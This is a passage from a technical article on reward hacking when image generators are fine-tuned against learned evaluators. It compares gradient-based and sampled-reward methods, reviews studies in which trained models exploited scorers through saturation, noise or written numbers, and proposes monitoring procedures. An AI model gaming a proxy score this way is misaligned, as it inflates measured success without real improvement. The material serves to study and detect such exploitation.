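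Practical results are consistent with an effective dimension smaller than the latent's. Clark and colleagues maximised the aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times faster with reward gradients than with DDPO, while the latent's dimension alone might suggest a speedup of tens of thousands of times. The ratio does not measure the effective dimension, because the two methods differ in too many other ways.

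### Two estimators with the same average

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights θ rather than a single image, so the relevant gradient is that of the average score, J(θ) = E[r(x)], where x is a sample from the generator's distribution p_θ. There are two standard ways to estimate this gradient from samples.

One of them differentiates the probabilities. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇_θ J = ∫ r(x) ∇_θ p_θ(x) dx = E[r(x) ∇_θ log p_θ(x)]

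This is the *score-function estimator*, or REINFORCE, which is the basis of policy-gradient reinforcement learning. (The "score function" is ∇_θ log p_θ, not the evaluator's score.) The formula uses the value of r but not its derivative. Subtracting a constant baseline from r usually reduces the noise. It leaves the average unchanged because ∇_θ log p_θ averages to zero.

The *pathwise estimator* differentiates the samples instead. If x = h(ε, θ), where the distribution of the random input ε does not depend on θ, then

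∇_θ J = E[(∂h/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓr(x)]

This is reward backpropagation. The change of variables from x to ε is known as reparameterisation.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives both estimators and shows that both are unbiased, which means that their average over many samples is the true gradient. A Gaussian generator makes the agreement easy to check. Let x = θ + σε, so that ∇_θ log p_θ(x) = (x − θ)/σ². Integration by parts gives

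E[r(x)(x − θ)/σ²] = E[r′(x)]

The left side is the score-function estimator and the right side is the pathwise one.

The score-function and pathwise formulas each hold only under certain conditions. If x is uniform between 0 and θ and r(x) = x, the average score is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2. The score-function formula gives −1/2 because it omits the effect of the interval's upper end moving with θ. The pathwise formula fails when r jumps, as with a count of detected people, but the score-function estimator still works. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the score-function estimator also applies to discrete variables, which is why it suits text.

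For a diffusion model, suppose each denoising step draws xₜ₋₁ = μ_θ(xₜ, t) + τₜεₜ, where μ_θ is the mean that the denoiser predicts and τₜ is the amount of fresh noise. The log-probability of the whole chain is a sum over steps, so the score-function estimate is

r(x₀) Σₜ (∂μ_θ/∂θ)ᵀ (xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ(xₜ, t)) / τₜ²

The pathwise estimate keeps the noise values εₜ fixed and backpropagates from r through all T steps. It has the same average as the score-function estimate if the sampler adds noise and nothing truncates the backward pass. With deterministic DDIM, τₜ is zero and the score-function formula divides by zero, so sampled-reward training needs a stochastic sampler. Reward backpropagation works with both deterministic and stochastic samplers. Clark and colleagues got similar results from DDIM and from ancestral sampling, which adds fresh noise along the chain.

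The objective therefore rewards exploitation equally in both methods, and neither estimator distinguishes q from e. If saturated images score higher, both average gradients point toward them to the same degree. Uehara and colleagues present PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and reward backpropagation as two ways to optimise the same objective, with the same optional KL penalty. They add that both can produce high-reward samples that may lie outside the original training data.

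### Variance and dimension

The estimators differ in how much they vary from sample to sample. Take a linear score r(x) = wᵀx and a generator x = θ + ε, where ε has d independent standard normal entries. With the average score as the baseline, one score-function estimate is (wᵀε)ε, the same product that random search averaged above. Its total variance is (d + 1)‖w‖². The pathwise estimate is always w, so its variance is zero.

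*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) observes that the variance of the score-function estimator often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives a variance bound for the pathwise estimator that doesn't depend on the dimension but rises with the square of the score's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope. The pathwise estimator can therefore have the higher variance when the score is very steep in places.

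For the score r(x) = 3x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) and a one-dimensional generator x = θ + ε, the pathwise gradient estimate is 3 + 10 cos(10,000x), which averages 3 but has a variance of 50. The score-function estimate also averages 3, but its variance is only 18 because the ripple barely changes the score's value. If the score is instead a sum of d such terms, one per dimension, the score-function variance rises to about 9(d + 1) for each entry of the gradient, while the pathwise variance stays at 50. The pathwise estimate therefore has the lower variance from five dimensions upward. At 16,384 dimensions, the score-function variance is about 147,000.

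A long denoising chain can also cause this unevenness, even if the evaluator is smooth. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* identifies exploding gradients as a common cause of high pathwise variance. This is consistent with the poor results of 50-step DRaFT, the only unbiased setting.

### Why the error has steep directions

A fast optimiser is risky in pixel space because the true objective is unlikely to make up most of g. People hardly notice when every colour value in a photograph shifts slightly without forming a visible pattern, so ∇q is close to zero in most directions. If the evaluator's score changes steeply in one of these directions, the change comes from the evaluator's error.

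Goodfellow and colleagues explain how many small weights can add up to make a score steep, but not why training leaves those weights in place. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) offers a reason. If an input coordinate is zero in every training example, the loss has zero derivative with respect to that coordinate's weights, so they keep their random starting values. The same holds for any direction in which the data never vary, because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs.

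The leftover weights can be large in total. For example, a linear score might have learned a weight of 3 for one useful direction and have random weights of about 0.01 in the other 786,431. Together, the random weights form a vector of length 0.01 × √786,431, or about 8.9. About 90% of the score gain from a gradient step would then come from directions absent from the training data. The theorem, which covers networks with one hidden layer, likewise shows that the gradient orthogonal to the data is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions.

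Photographs don't lie exactly in a linear subspace, but neighbouring pixels have similar values, so photographs vary very little along directions that look like static. The common evaluators are also much deeper than the networks in the theorem. According to the paper, a large gradient at one point does not guarantee an adversarial perturbation, because the slope may flatten nearby.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, show that small adversarial perturbations can exist before any training. They study networks with random weights whose layers get narrower toward the output. For most such networks and most inputs x of dimension d, a perturbation of length of order ‖x‖/√d is adversarial, and gradient descent with small enough steps is guaranteed to find it. At d = 786,432, that is about a thousandth of the image's length. Training would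 have to remove these directions, and the previous argument suggests that often nothing in the training would cause that.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which is that some of the faint patterns are useful. They altered images so that a classifier assigned them to a wrong class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the patterns must carry real information about the classes. A preference model could learn a similar pattern. If people prefer one generator's images, a faint texture that this generator leaves in them would predict people's choices, and an optimiser could add that texture to a bad picture.

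Whether an error can be fixed without losing accuracy depends on which explanation applies. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each update, could remove leftover random weights without affecting accuracy on the data, but removing a useful pattern would make the evaluator less accurate, at least on images like those it was trained on. Both kinds of error probably exist in the same evaluator.

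A failed experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that real evaluators' gradients change quickly between similar images. They tried to reduce the computation in DRaFT-LV by calculating the evaluator's pixel gradient once and reusing it for the re-noised copies of the image. Training became unstable and ineffective. They suggest that the gradient at the original image may be a poor substitute for the gradient at a slightly different copy. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise traces reward hacking to sharp regions of the score.

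### What else differs in practice

Two training runs can differ even when their gradients are equal on average. One reason is that an optimiser that averages scores over random perturbations climbs a smoothed version of the score, in which narrow peaks are lower.

Suppose an evaluator's score includes a term 0.001 sin(100xᵢ) for every colour value xᵢ of a 512 × 512 image, where colour values range from 0 to 1. Gradient ascent on a single image can move each value to the nearest peak of its sine term, a change of at most 0.031, or eight of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. This raises the score by about 786 on average. If the optimiser instead compares scores averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the averaging shrinks each sine term by a factor of about 270,000, so all the terms together add at most 0.003 to the score. Shen and colleagues' limit on the slope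 of a noise-averaged loss generalises this effect.

This contrast applies to a single input, where plain gradient ascent has no noise to average over. In fine-tuning, both estimators average over the sampler's noise, so with the same sampler they optimize the same smoothed objective. In practice the samplers often differ, because reward backpropagation commonly uses deterministic DDIM, while policy-gradient training needs noise within the chain. It is unclear how much that noise protects against fine patterns, because samplers add little of it near the end of sampling, when those patterns form.

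Policy-gradient methods also restrict the size of their updates. PPO compares the probability of a sampled denoising step under the new and old weights. If w is the ratio and A is the reward minus a baseline, PPO maximises

min(Aw, A·clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c))

where "clip" limits w to the given range. (Uehara and colleagues' printed algorithm minimises a cost but keeps the "min", which should then be "max".) With c = 0.1, the incentive to make a well-scoring step more likely disappears once its probability has risen by 10%, until the next round of samples. Uehara and colleagues credit PPO's stability to such conservative updates. But clipping limits only the change per round. Fifty rounds at the limit could make a step 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely.

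Another difference comes from optimisers such as Adam, which divide each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. Clark and colleagues use a variant called AdamW. If most of that size is noise, the consistent part of the gradient moves the weight less, so two estimators with the same average can produce different average updates.

Truncation changes the average gradient, so the proof of equal averages does not cover one-step methods such as DRaFT-1, DRaFT-LV and ReFL. This bias may partly explain why the DRaFT-1 gradient is nearly perpendicular to long-chain gradients. If late-step training encourages exploitation, as the FLUX.1-dev comparison suggested, some of the exploitation in these methods may come from truncation rather than from using gradients.

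Clark and colleagues also tested Deterministic Policy Gradient, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that combines the two approaches. It trains a second network to predict the final score from an intermediate state, then follows that network's gradient. This covers the full chain without long backpropagation. The method raised the HPSv2 score faster than 50-step DRaFT but more slowly than the truncated versions.

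The simplest difference is that a reward-gradient run has usually reached a higher score after the same number of updates. A comparison at that point would therefore show more exploitation even if both methods exploited the evaluator equally at any given score. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, reports that a KL penalty slowed reward growth, but that runs with and without it showed qualitatively similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. Comparisons of gradients with sampled rewards should therefore match runs by score as well as by number of updates.

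### Whether gradients lead to different exploits

Under the variance argument, gradients and sampled scores lead to the same exploits at different speeds. Some researchers suspect that gradients also change which exploits appear. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a Pinterest team's hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more susceptible to reward hacking because they access the reward gradient directly. In one version of this idea, gradients favour high-frequency noise and other patterns that a sampling method would rarely produce by chance.

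Sampling noise plausibly explains this, even though the averages are equal. In an estimate pooled from N scores, the noise along any one direction is about ‖g‖/√N. With N = 50,000, the signal is about 11 times the noise for a direction that accounts for 5% of the gradient's length, but only about a fifth of the noise for one that accounts for 0.1%. A golden tint that raises the score for every prompt could be in the first group, and a faint pattern that has to be different for each image could be in the second. Training on sampled scores would then pick up the tint early and the faint patterns much later, if at all, whereas the reward gradient contains both from the first update.

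In the available examples, the exploits overlap between methods. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* finds that reinforcement learning also produces unrealistic, artifact-heavy images with high scores across a wide range of rewards. *GARDO* (2025) lists extreme saturation and visual noise as typical exploits, citing one work on reward backpropagation and one on direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected outputs without a reward gradient. The cat-textured mice came from training with reward gradients, yet their fur was a visible change rather than invisible noise.

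A direct test would train the same generator with each method, using the same evaluator, prompts, trainable weights and stochastic sampler. The gradient method would backpropagate through the full sampling chain. Researchers would save each model when it reached the same evaluator scores, regardless of the number of updates, and have people rate the images. They could then slightly blur, resize or compress the images and rescore them with the evaluator. If gradients favour fine patterns, the gradient-trained model's images should lose more of their score and get lower human ratings at matched evaluator scores. If the methods differ only in variance and speed, the two models should give similar results.

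Two more runs would help identify the cause of any difference. One would truncate the backward pass to show how much of the difference comes from training only the late steps. The other would add random noise to the full reward gradient until its variance matched that of the sampled estimate. If the exploits then resembled those of the sampled-reward run, variance would be enough to explain which exploits appear.

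## What comparisons of gradient and sampled-reward training have found

The earliest direct comparison was between DRaFT and DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that clips its updates as PPO does. Black, Janner and colleagues introduced DDPO in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

The speedup of more than 200 times that Clark and colleagues reported comes from this comparison, which used the aesthetic predictor and 45 animal prompts. DDPO's developers provided its score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. They reran the experiment because their original code for the aesthetic reward had a bug.

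A factor of 200 would reduce 50,000 queries to 250. With one query per image and four images per update, DRaFT would need about 60 updates to match DDPO. Runs of this size lasted 2,000 updates, so DRaFT probably trained for more than 30 times as long as that. The gradient-trained generators eventually collapsed to near-identical images. The comparison is good evidence about speed, but it is weak evidence about exploitation because Clark and colleagues don't show whether DDPO would also have collapsed if it had continued to an equally high score.

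Black and colleagues report that DDPO training on the aesthetic reward also shifted a model's animal pictures from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. Under both methods, the images drifted toward a style that the predictor favours.

### The Pinterest study

The largest comparison with human raters comes mainly from Pinterest. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 in five ways, with ImageReward as the evaluator and 1.5 million prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. ReFL and DRaFT, in its DRaFT-LV version, follow the evaluator's gradient. The other three methods use only its scores:

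- The team's own policy-gradient method adapts DDPO to millions of prompts.
- Reward-weighted training generates images with the original model, then fine-tunes on them and gives the high-scoring ones more weight.
- RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring of its own recent images.

The team trained each model until its score stopped rising, except RAFT, which diverged. The scores below are averages on DiffusionDB test prompts. No method optimised the aesthetic score.

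| Method | Follows the reward gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2, no fine-tuning | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

The team collected human ratings on 300 prompts from DiffusionDB and 100 from PartiPrompts, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Five raters judged each pair of images, one from the policy-gradient model and one from another model, both made from the same prompt and random seed. They chose the better image for quality and fit to the prompt, and preferred the policy-gradient model to the original Stable Diffusion 2 in 80.3% of judgements.

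Every comparison included the policy-gradient model, so raters never compared ReFL directly with DRaFT. The third and fourth places of these two methods appear to reflect how often each lost to the policy-gradient model. Such a ranking is reasonable when the gaps are large, but two models can do equally well against a third and still differ when raters compare them directly.

ReFL has by far the highest ImageReward score but only the fourth-best human rank. A difference in taste between the raters and the evaluator probably doesn't explain this, because the team based its rating guidelines on those used by ImageReward's annotators. The images are more informative, since ReFL and DRaFT often produced overly detailed pictures with high-frequency noise (fine grain that varies from pixel to pixel). This result is the basis for the Pinterest hypothesis, mentioned earlier, that direct access to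 the gradient makes reward hacking more likely.

### Other explanations for the ranking

The policy-gradient run also trained with the original denoising loss on 12 million real images, which pulls the generator back toward ordinary pictures and could account for some of the run's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues removed this pretraining loss, the policy-gradient model produced grainy artefacts and less realistic images after the same number of iterations. Their printed example is a portrait from another task, so the reward in that run may not have been ImageReward, but it shows that graininess can appear even when training doesn't use the reward's gradient.

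ReFL, RAFT and reward-weighted training also used batches of real images, a safeguard that only DRaFT lacked, according to the published settings. DRaFT was also the only method whose aesthetic score fell below the original model's on the DiffusionDB prompts.

The aesthetic score is also a poor independent check here, because the team kept only real images with high scores from the aesthetic predictor. Training on them should raise the aesthetic score whatever reward the generator is optimising. DRaFT's lower aesthetic score may therefore have little to do with its use of gradients.

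DRaFT and the policy-gradient method ended with almost the same ImageReward score, 0.818 and 0.845, so this is close to a comparison at equal score, though not by design. Raters preferred the policy-gradient images. But the two runs differed in more than the pretraining loss. DRaFT trained only LoRA weights and backpropagated through only the last denoising step. Its learning rate was a quarter of the one Clark and colleagues used for their large runs, although its batches were much larger.

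The ReFL comparison has the opposite problem. ReFL was trained with the pretraining loss, but its ImageReward score rose by 1.12, compared with 0.675 for the policy-gradient method, so raters judged a model that had been optimized much further against the evaluator. Images from an earlier ReFL checkpoint with a score near 0.845 would have made a fairer comparison.

The methods that used only sampled scores came first, second and last in the human ranking, so the ranking doesn't cleanly separate them from the gradient methods. Among ReFL, DRaFT and reward-weighted training, a higher ImageReward score went with a worse human rank, as one would expect if over-optimisation depended mainly on how far the score had risen. The policy-gradient model doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because of its pretraining loss or because sampled rewards are safer. The study provides good evidence that ReFL exploited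 ImageReward, but it can't show that access to the gradient was the cause.

### Which method is faster

Zhang and colleagues also present their method as quick to converge, with about 1,000 training steps compared with about 4,000 for DRaFT. Their steps differ greatly in size. Each policy-gradient step generates 2,048 images and makes five weight updates. DRaFT used three images on each of 128 GPUs, or 384 per step. Multiplying these figures out gives a different picture:

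| Cost to convergence | DRaFT-LV | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Weight updates | about 4,000 | about 5,000 |
| Images generated | about 1.5 million | about 2 million |
| Hours on 128 GPUs | 8.4 | 12.1 |

DRaFT needed four times as many steps but about 30% less time. Its advantage in images generated was only a factor of 1.3, compared with the factor of 200 that Clark and colleagues reported.

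The two studies measured speed differently. Clark and colleagues measured how quickly each method raised the score on a narrow set of prompts, while Zhang and colleagues timed each run until its score levelled off, and the runs levelled off at different scores. Batch size probably also matters. DRaFT gains less from extra images in a batch because its gradient estimates are less noisy. In their large runs, Clark and colleagues generated only about 160,000 images, roughly a tenth as many as in the Pinterest run, so DRaFT could perhaps have reached a similar score in the Pinterest setting with much less compute.

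### Exploitation without a reward gradient

Rewards based on JPEG compression allow a rough comparison of the images each method finds. Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed file. Clark and colleagues measured how much an image changes when their differentiable version of JPEG compresses and restores it.

Black and colleagues found that DDPO removed the backgrounds and smoothed the animals when they rewarded small files. DRaFT produced plain, uniform backgrounds and animals with little fine detail when Clark and colleagues rewarded easy compression. When the reward favored images that were hard to compress, DDPO added high-frequency noise and sharp edges, similar to the fine texture that DRaFT produced.

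A method that uses only scores can therefore find high-frequency patterns, at least when they raise the reward by a large amount. Sampling noise may still hide faint patterns that each have a small effect. The example shows what DDPO can find, but it doesn't show a mistake by a learned evaluator, because the reward was for poor compression and noisy images do compress poorly.

A generator trained with DDPO exploited a learned evaluator when Black and colleagues rewarded images for matching their prompts. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and the reward measured how similar the description was to the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the image instead of showing that many, and LLaVA treated the written number as evidence of the count.

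A person would notice this mistake at once. The method found it without a gradient, and an ordinary reward gradient could not have passed through LLaVA's written descriptions. Presumably some early samples contained marks that resembled writing, and training reinforced those marks because the samples scored higher.

Optimising the same reward for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" made the images match their prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward didn't specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may have contained more drawings than photographs of animals doing such things, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. The style would be a shortcut to a higher score only under the second explanation.

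Zhang and colleagues rewarded a generator for showing people with a balanced range of skin tones, as judged by a frozen classifier. Training with RAFT improved the balance but made the portraits oversaturated and less realistic.

Their policy-gradient model's outputs became less diverse when they trained it on ImageReward. They measured skin-tone imbalance as the distance between the actual shares of four skin-tone groups and equal shares, which is 0 for perfect balance and about 0.87 if everyone falls into one group. Training increased it from 0.567 to 0.659. This loss of diversity is much milder than a collapse to one image, but it occurred with the method that raters liked best. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) describes severe loss of diversity as one of the main harms of reward hacking in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

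### Several rewards, the same artefacts

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* examines exploitation with sampled rewards in more detail. Its generator is Janus-Pro, which produces images as sequences of discrete tokens rather than by diffusion. The team trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPSv2.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt are present.
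- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

The team also tracked each model with the other evaluators during training. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for composition and fit to the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did roughly the reverse. PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier gains but did not remove the problem.

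The images showed biases specific to each reward. HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds, while the detector and ORM tended to lead to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Images from every reward also had structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

A test of whether the evaluators could recognise these faults used 202 pairs of images, each pair containing one image with artefacts and one without for the same prompt. An evaluator earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.50. HPSv2 averaged 0.53, the aesthetic predictor 0.42 and ImageReward 0.68. Grounding DINO averaged 0.58, but 143 of its pairs were ties.

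Avoiding artefacts therefore did little to raise the reward. The test doesn't settle whether the reward merely failed to penalise artefacts during training or actively favoured them. Even if it didn't favour them, a generator can drift into malformed images when fixing them doesn't raise the score and other changes that do raise it happen to distort the objects.

The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, is a further evaluator that looks for such faults. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

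r = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The team used about 200 labelled images to automatically improve the wording of the question put to Qwen, without retraining the model. A language model proposed new wordings based on cases misjudged with the current wording, and the program kept those that best separated clean images from faulty ones. The resulting evaluator scored 0.80 on the pairs.

Adding ArtifactReward made the images more realistic for every original reward tested. The table shows the results for HPSv2 on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, judged the images.

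| Janus-Pro model | Reward | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

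HPSv2 alone improved the smaller model on all three measures, so its training was not pure exploitation. The problem is clearer in the larger model, whose images became more attractive but less realistic and matched their prompts slightly less well. A better generator may have less room for real improvement, so exploitation would account for more of any further rise in its score.

ArtifactReward is also a frozen learned evaluator, and a generator trained against it for long enough might learn to produce artefacts that Qwen doesn't detect. The benchmark results also come from model judges rather than people. The study shows that training with sampled rewards leads to exploitation, but it can't show whether gradients would lead to more, because it included no gradient-trained model.

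### Recent comparisons and the missing experiment

*VARD* (2025) proposes a reinforcement-learning method that learns to predict the final reward from intermediate denoising states. On the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and ImageReward, the method scored higher than ReFL and DRaFT-1 with fewer training samples, and the paper reports that it resisted reward hacking better. The full method includes a KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the original generator. A version without the penalty resisted reward hacking less, so the penalty probably explains at least part of the advantage.

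*ReDiF* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train generators that need only a few denoising steps, compares policy optimisation with direct backpropagation, using the same starting weights, reward and budget for both. But the backpropagation runs also use a deterministic chain and a truncated backward pass, and *ReDiF* acknowledges that its comparison measures all these differences together. An equal budget would also usually leave the two methods at different scores. *ReDiF* adds that policy optimisation can exploit the reward too.

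A limited search found no comparison from 2025 or 2026 that matched gradient and sampled-reward training by score, or by distance from the original generator. The Pinterest study would be a good starting point for the matched-score test proposed earlier. Researchers could use ImageReward as the evaluator and train four models, two with each method, one with the pretraining loss and one without it.

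Human raters could compare the two methods' images at ImageReward scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With 400 prompts, the margin of error on the preference rate would be at most about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a 60% to 40% preference. If raters preferred the sampled-reward images only when both models were trained without the pretraining loss, that loss would be an effective safeguard for either method. If they also preferred them when both models were trained with it, Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis would have much better support.

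Matching models by their distance from the original would require a second set of checkpoints. The researchers could measure the KL divergence between each model's denoising chain and the original one, then compare models that had moved equally far. Two models with the same score may have changed by very different amounts, and images from the one that moved further could look worse because it had lost more of the original generator's abilities. If the gradient-trained images were worse at equal score but not at equal distance, the extra drift would be the more likely cause, and limiting drift might be enough to fix the problem.

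## Recognising exploitation during and after training

A training score can rise whether a generator is improving or exploiting its evaluator, so a developer needs other measurements to distinguish the two. Deciding beforehand what would count as failure also helps. *GARDO* uses a strict definition of reward hacking, in which a generator that maximises the proxy score does worse on the true objective than the generator it started from. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) similarly describes scores that increase while people judge the images to be worse. Exploitation begins before the images get worse, when the score rises without a matching improvement. A sensible policy is to investigate when the improvement stops and to end the run if the images get worse.

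### A monitoring procedure

Before training starts, the developer picks about 50 prompts from outside the training set and four random seeds for each, then saves the 200 images the original generator makes from them. During training, the developer generates images from the same prompts and seeds with every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Each new image has a counterpart from the original generator, so small changes are easier to detect than in two unrelated batches.

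Training with reward gradients needs early checkpoints. By the earlier estimate, DRaFT needed only about 60 updates to reach a score that took DDPO 50,000 queries, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* finds that hacking can emerge very early in training. A run of 2,000 updates could save checkpoints after 10, 20, 40 and 80 updates, then after every 100, for a total of 24 checkpoints and 4,800 test images. One of the small runs by Clark and colleagues generated 8,000 images for training, so testing would add 60% to the number of images generated. In their large runs, it would add only about 3%.

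| What to record | When | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | Every update | It rises far above the scores of ordinary generators |
| Two or more held-out evaluators | Every checkpoint | They level off or fall while the training score rises |
| Difference between images from different seeds | Every checkpoint | It falls steadily for the same prompt |
| High-frequency content | Every checkpoint | It rises for most prompts, or narrow peaks appear |
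| Images for the fixed prompts | Every checkpoint | Unrelated prompts share a style, palette or background |
| Blind human comparison | After any warning, and before release | Raters prefer the original generator or an earlier checkpoint |

One possible rule is to pause training when a held-out score falls at two checkpoints in a row while the training score rises, or when the difference between seeds drops to half its original value. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and there seems to be no published standard. Human raters then compare the current checkpoint with the last one before the decline. If they prefer the earlier one, the run ends.

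Developers should keep every checkpoint, because a run can deteriorate suddenly. When *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2, its measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of the usual 3,000.

### Reading a held-out score

Scores from a second evaluator are hard to interpret, as Clark and colleagues' table of HPSv2 scores shows. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.2695. Training it on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV raises this to 0.3536, a gain of 0.0841, while training it on PickScore raises it to 0.2870, a gain of 0.0175. The second gain is about 21% of the first, but it is hard to tell whether the other 79% is exploitation.

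That conclusion assumes that the evaluators reward the same qualities. Clark and colleagues found that HPSv2 encourages more colourful and less photorealistic images. The share of the gain is also larger for photographs (26%) than for the table's other three categories (about 19% each), as one might expect if the evaluators rewarded different qualities.

The two generators may also have been optimised by different amounts, even after an equal number of updates, because PickScore's gradients differ in size from HPSv2's. The 21% describes the PickScore-trained generator, but someone monitoring a run on HPSv2 needs to know the HPSv2-trained generator's PickScore. Clark and colleagues measured this too, and call it only an approximate measure of over-optimisation.

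In the same table, the best generator without reward fine-tuning, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, scores 0.2786, which is 0.0091 above Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training on HPSv2 raised the score by more than nine times that margin. The images may still be good, but a score that high is a warning sign because it lies well outside the range in which anyone has checked HPSv2 against human choices.

Xu and colleagues tested several evaluators with human raters, which helps show what a gap between evaluators means. They used an evaluator either to choose the best of 64 images or to fine-tune the generator with ReFL. The results below are for real users' prompts.

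| Method | Evaluator used | ImageReward score | Wins against Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.106 | – |
| Best of 64 | PickScore | 0.703 | 72.2% |
| Best of 64 | ImageReward | 1.337 | 73.3% |
| ReFL | PickScore | 0.462 | 56.9% |
| ReFL | ImageReward | 0.607 | 58.4% |

Choosing images with PickScore gained only 49% as much ImageReward score as choosing them with ImageReward, yet raters liked the two sets almost equally. The extra ImageReward points therefore came with almost no increase in how much raters liked the images, but also with no visible harm. A gap between evaluators can show that the training score is inflated without showing that the images have become worse.

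With ReFL, the share was 71%. On a second set of prompts, the PickScore-trained generator scored slightly higher on ImageReward than the ImageReward-trained one did (0.491 versus 0.482). Since the share can range from 21% to over 100%, no single value marks the start of exploitation. Following one generator's held-out scores over time is more useful. Zhai and colleagues, for example, averaged the reward and a separate CLIPScore over five seeds and plotted both against the number of optimisation steps. When they optimised for darkness, stopping earlier would have given a lower reward but a better fit to the prompt.

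### Choosing the held-out evaluator

HPSv2 and PickScore both started from OpenCLIP-H, and Eyring and colleagues used a CLIPScore model with the same architecture, ViT-H/14. If training leaves weights unchanged in directions where the training data never vary, two evaluators that started from the same weights probably keep some of the same adversarial directions. An image that exploits HPSv2 through one of these directions would also raise PickScore, so using PickScore to check for exploitation would miss it.

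How often this happens is unclear. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, but a limited search found no direct measurement for image reward models. In the Janus-Pro experiments, PickScore did not rise consistently during training on HPSv2, which suggests that the overlap is incomplete. A direct test would optimise images against HPSv2, score them with PickScore and ImageReward, and compare the gains with those from random changes of the same size.

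ImageReward is a better model to pair with HPSv2 in this respect because it builds on BLIP. (Clark and colleagues mistakenly call it a fine-tuned CLIP model.) The two are still not independent, since both used prompts from DiffusionDB and learned from the preferences of people who may share tastes. ImageReward also did better than HPSv2 on the 202 pairs of clean and faulty images in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*.

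Measures of image quality that ignore the prompt did no better than HPSv2 on those pairs. MANIQA scored 0.39, so it usually rated the faulty image higher, and DeQA scored 0.51, about chance. UnifiedReward, which builds on a vision-language model, scored 0.65. It gave 92 pairs equal scores but was right on 86 of the other 110. An evaluator that often gives equal scores can be fairly reliable when it does distinguish two images, but it will miss many faults.

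Neither an object detector nor FID needs preference data. A detector can check whether the requested objects are present, but it is a poor test of whether they look right. FID penalises any change in style, including one that users want.

Combining measurements into one number can hide a decline in one of them. Training the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with Grounding DINO as the evaluator left its overall WISE score unchanged at 0.469. Realism fell from 0.547 to 0.517, but a slightly better fit to the prompts offset this. Developers should therefore plot the components separately.

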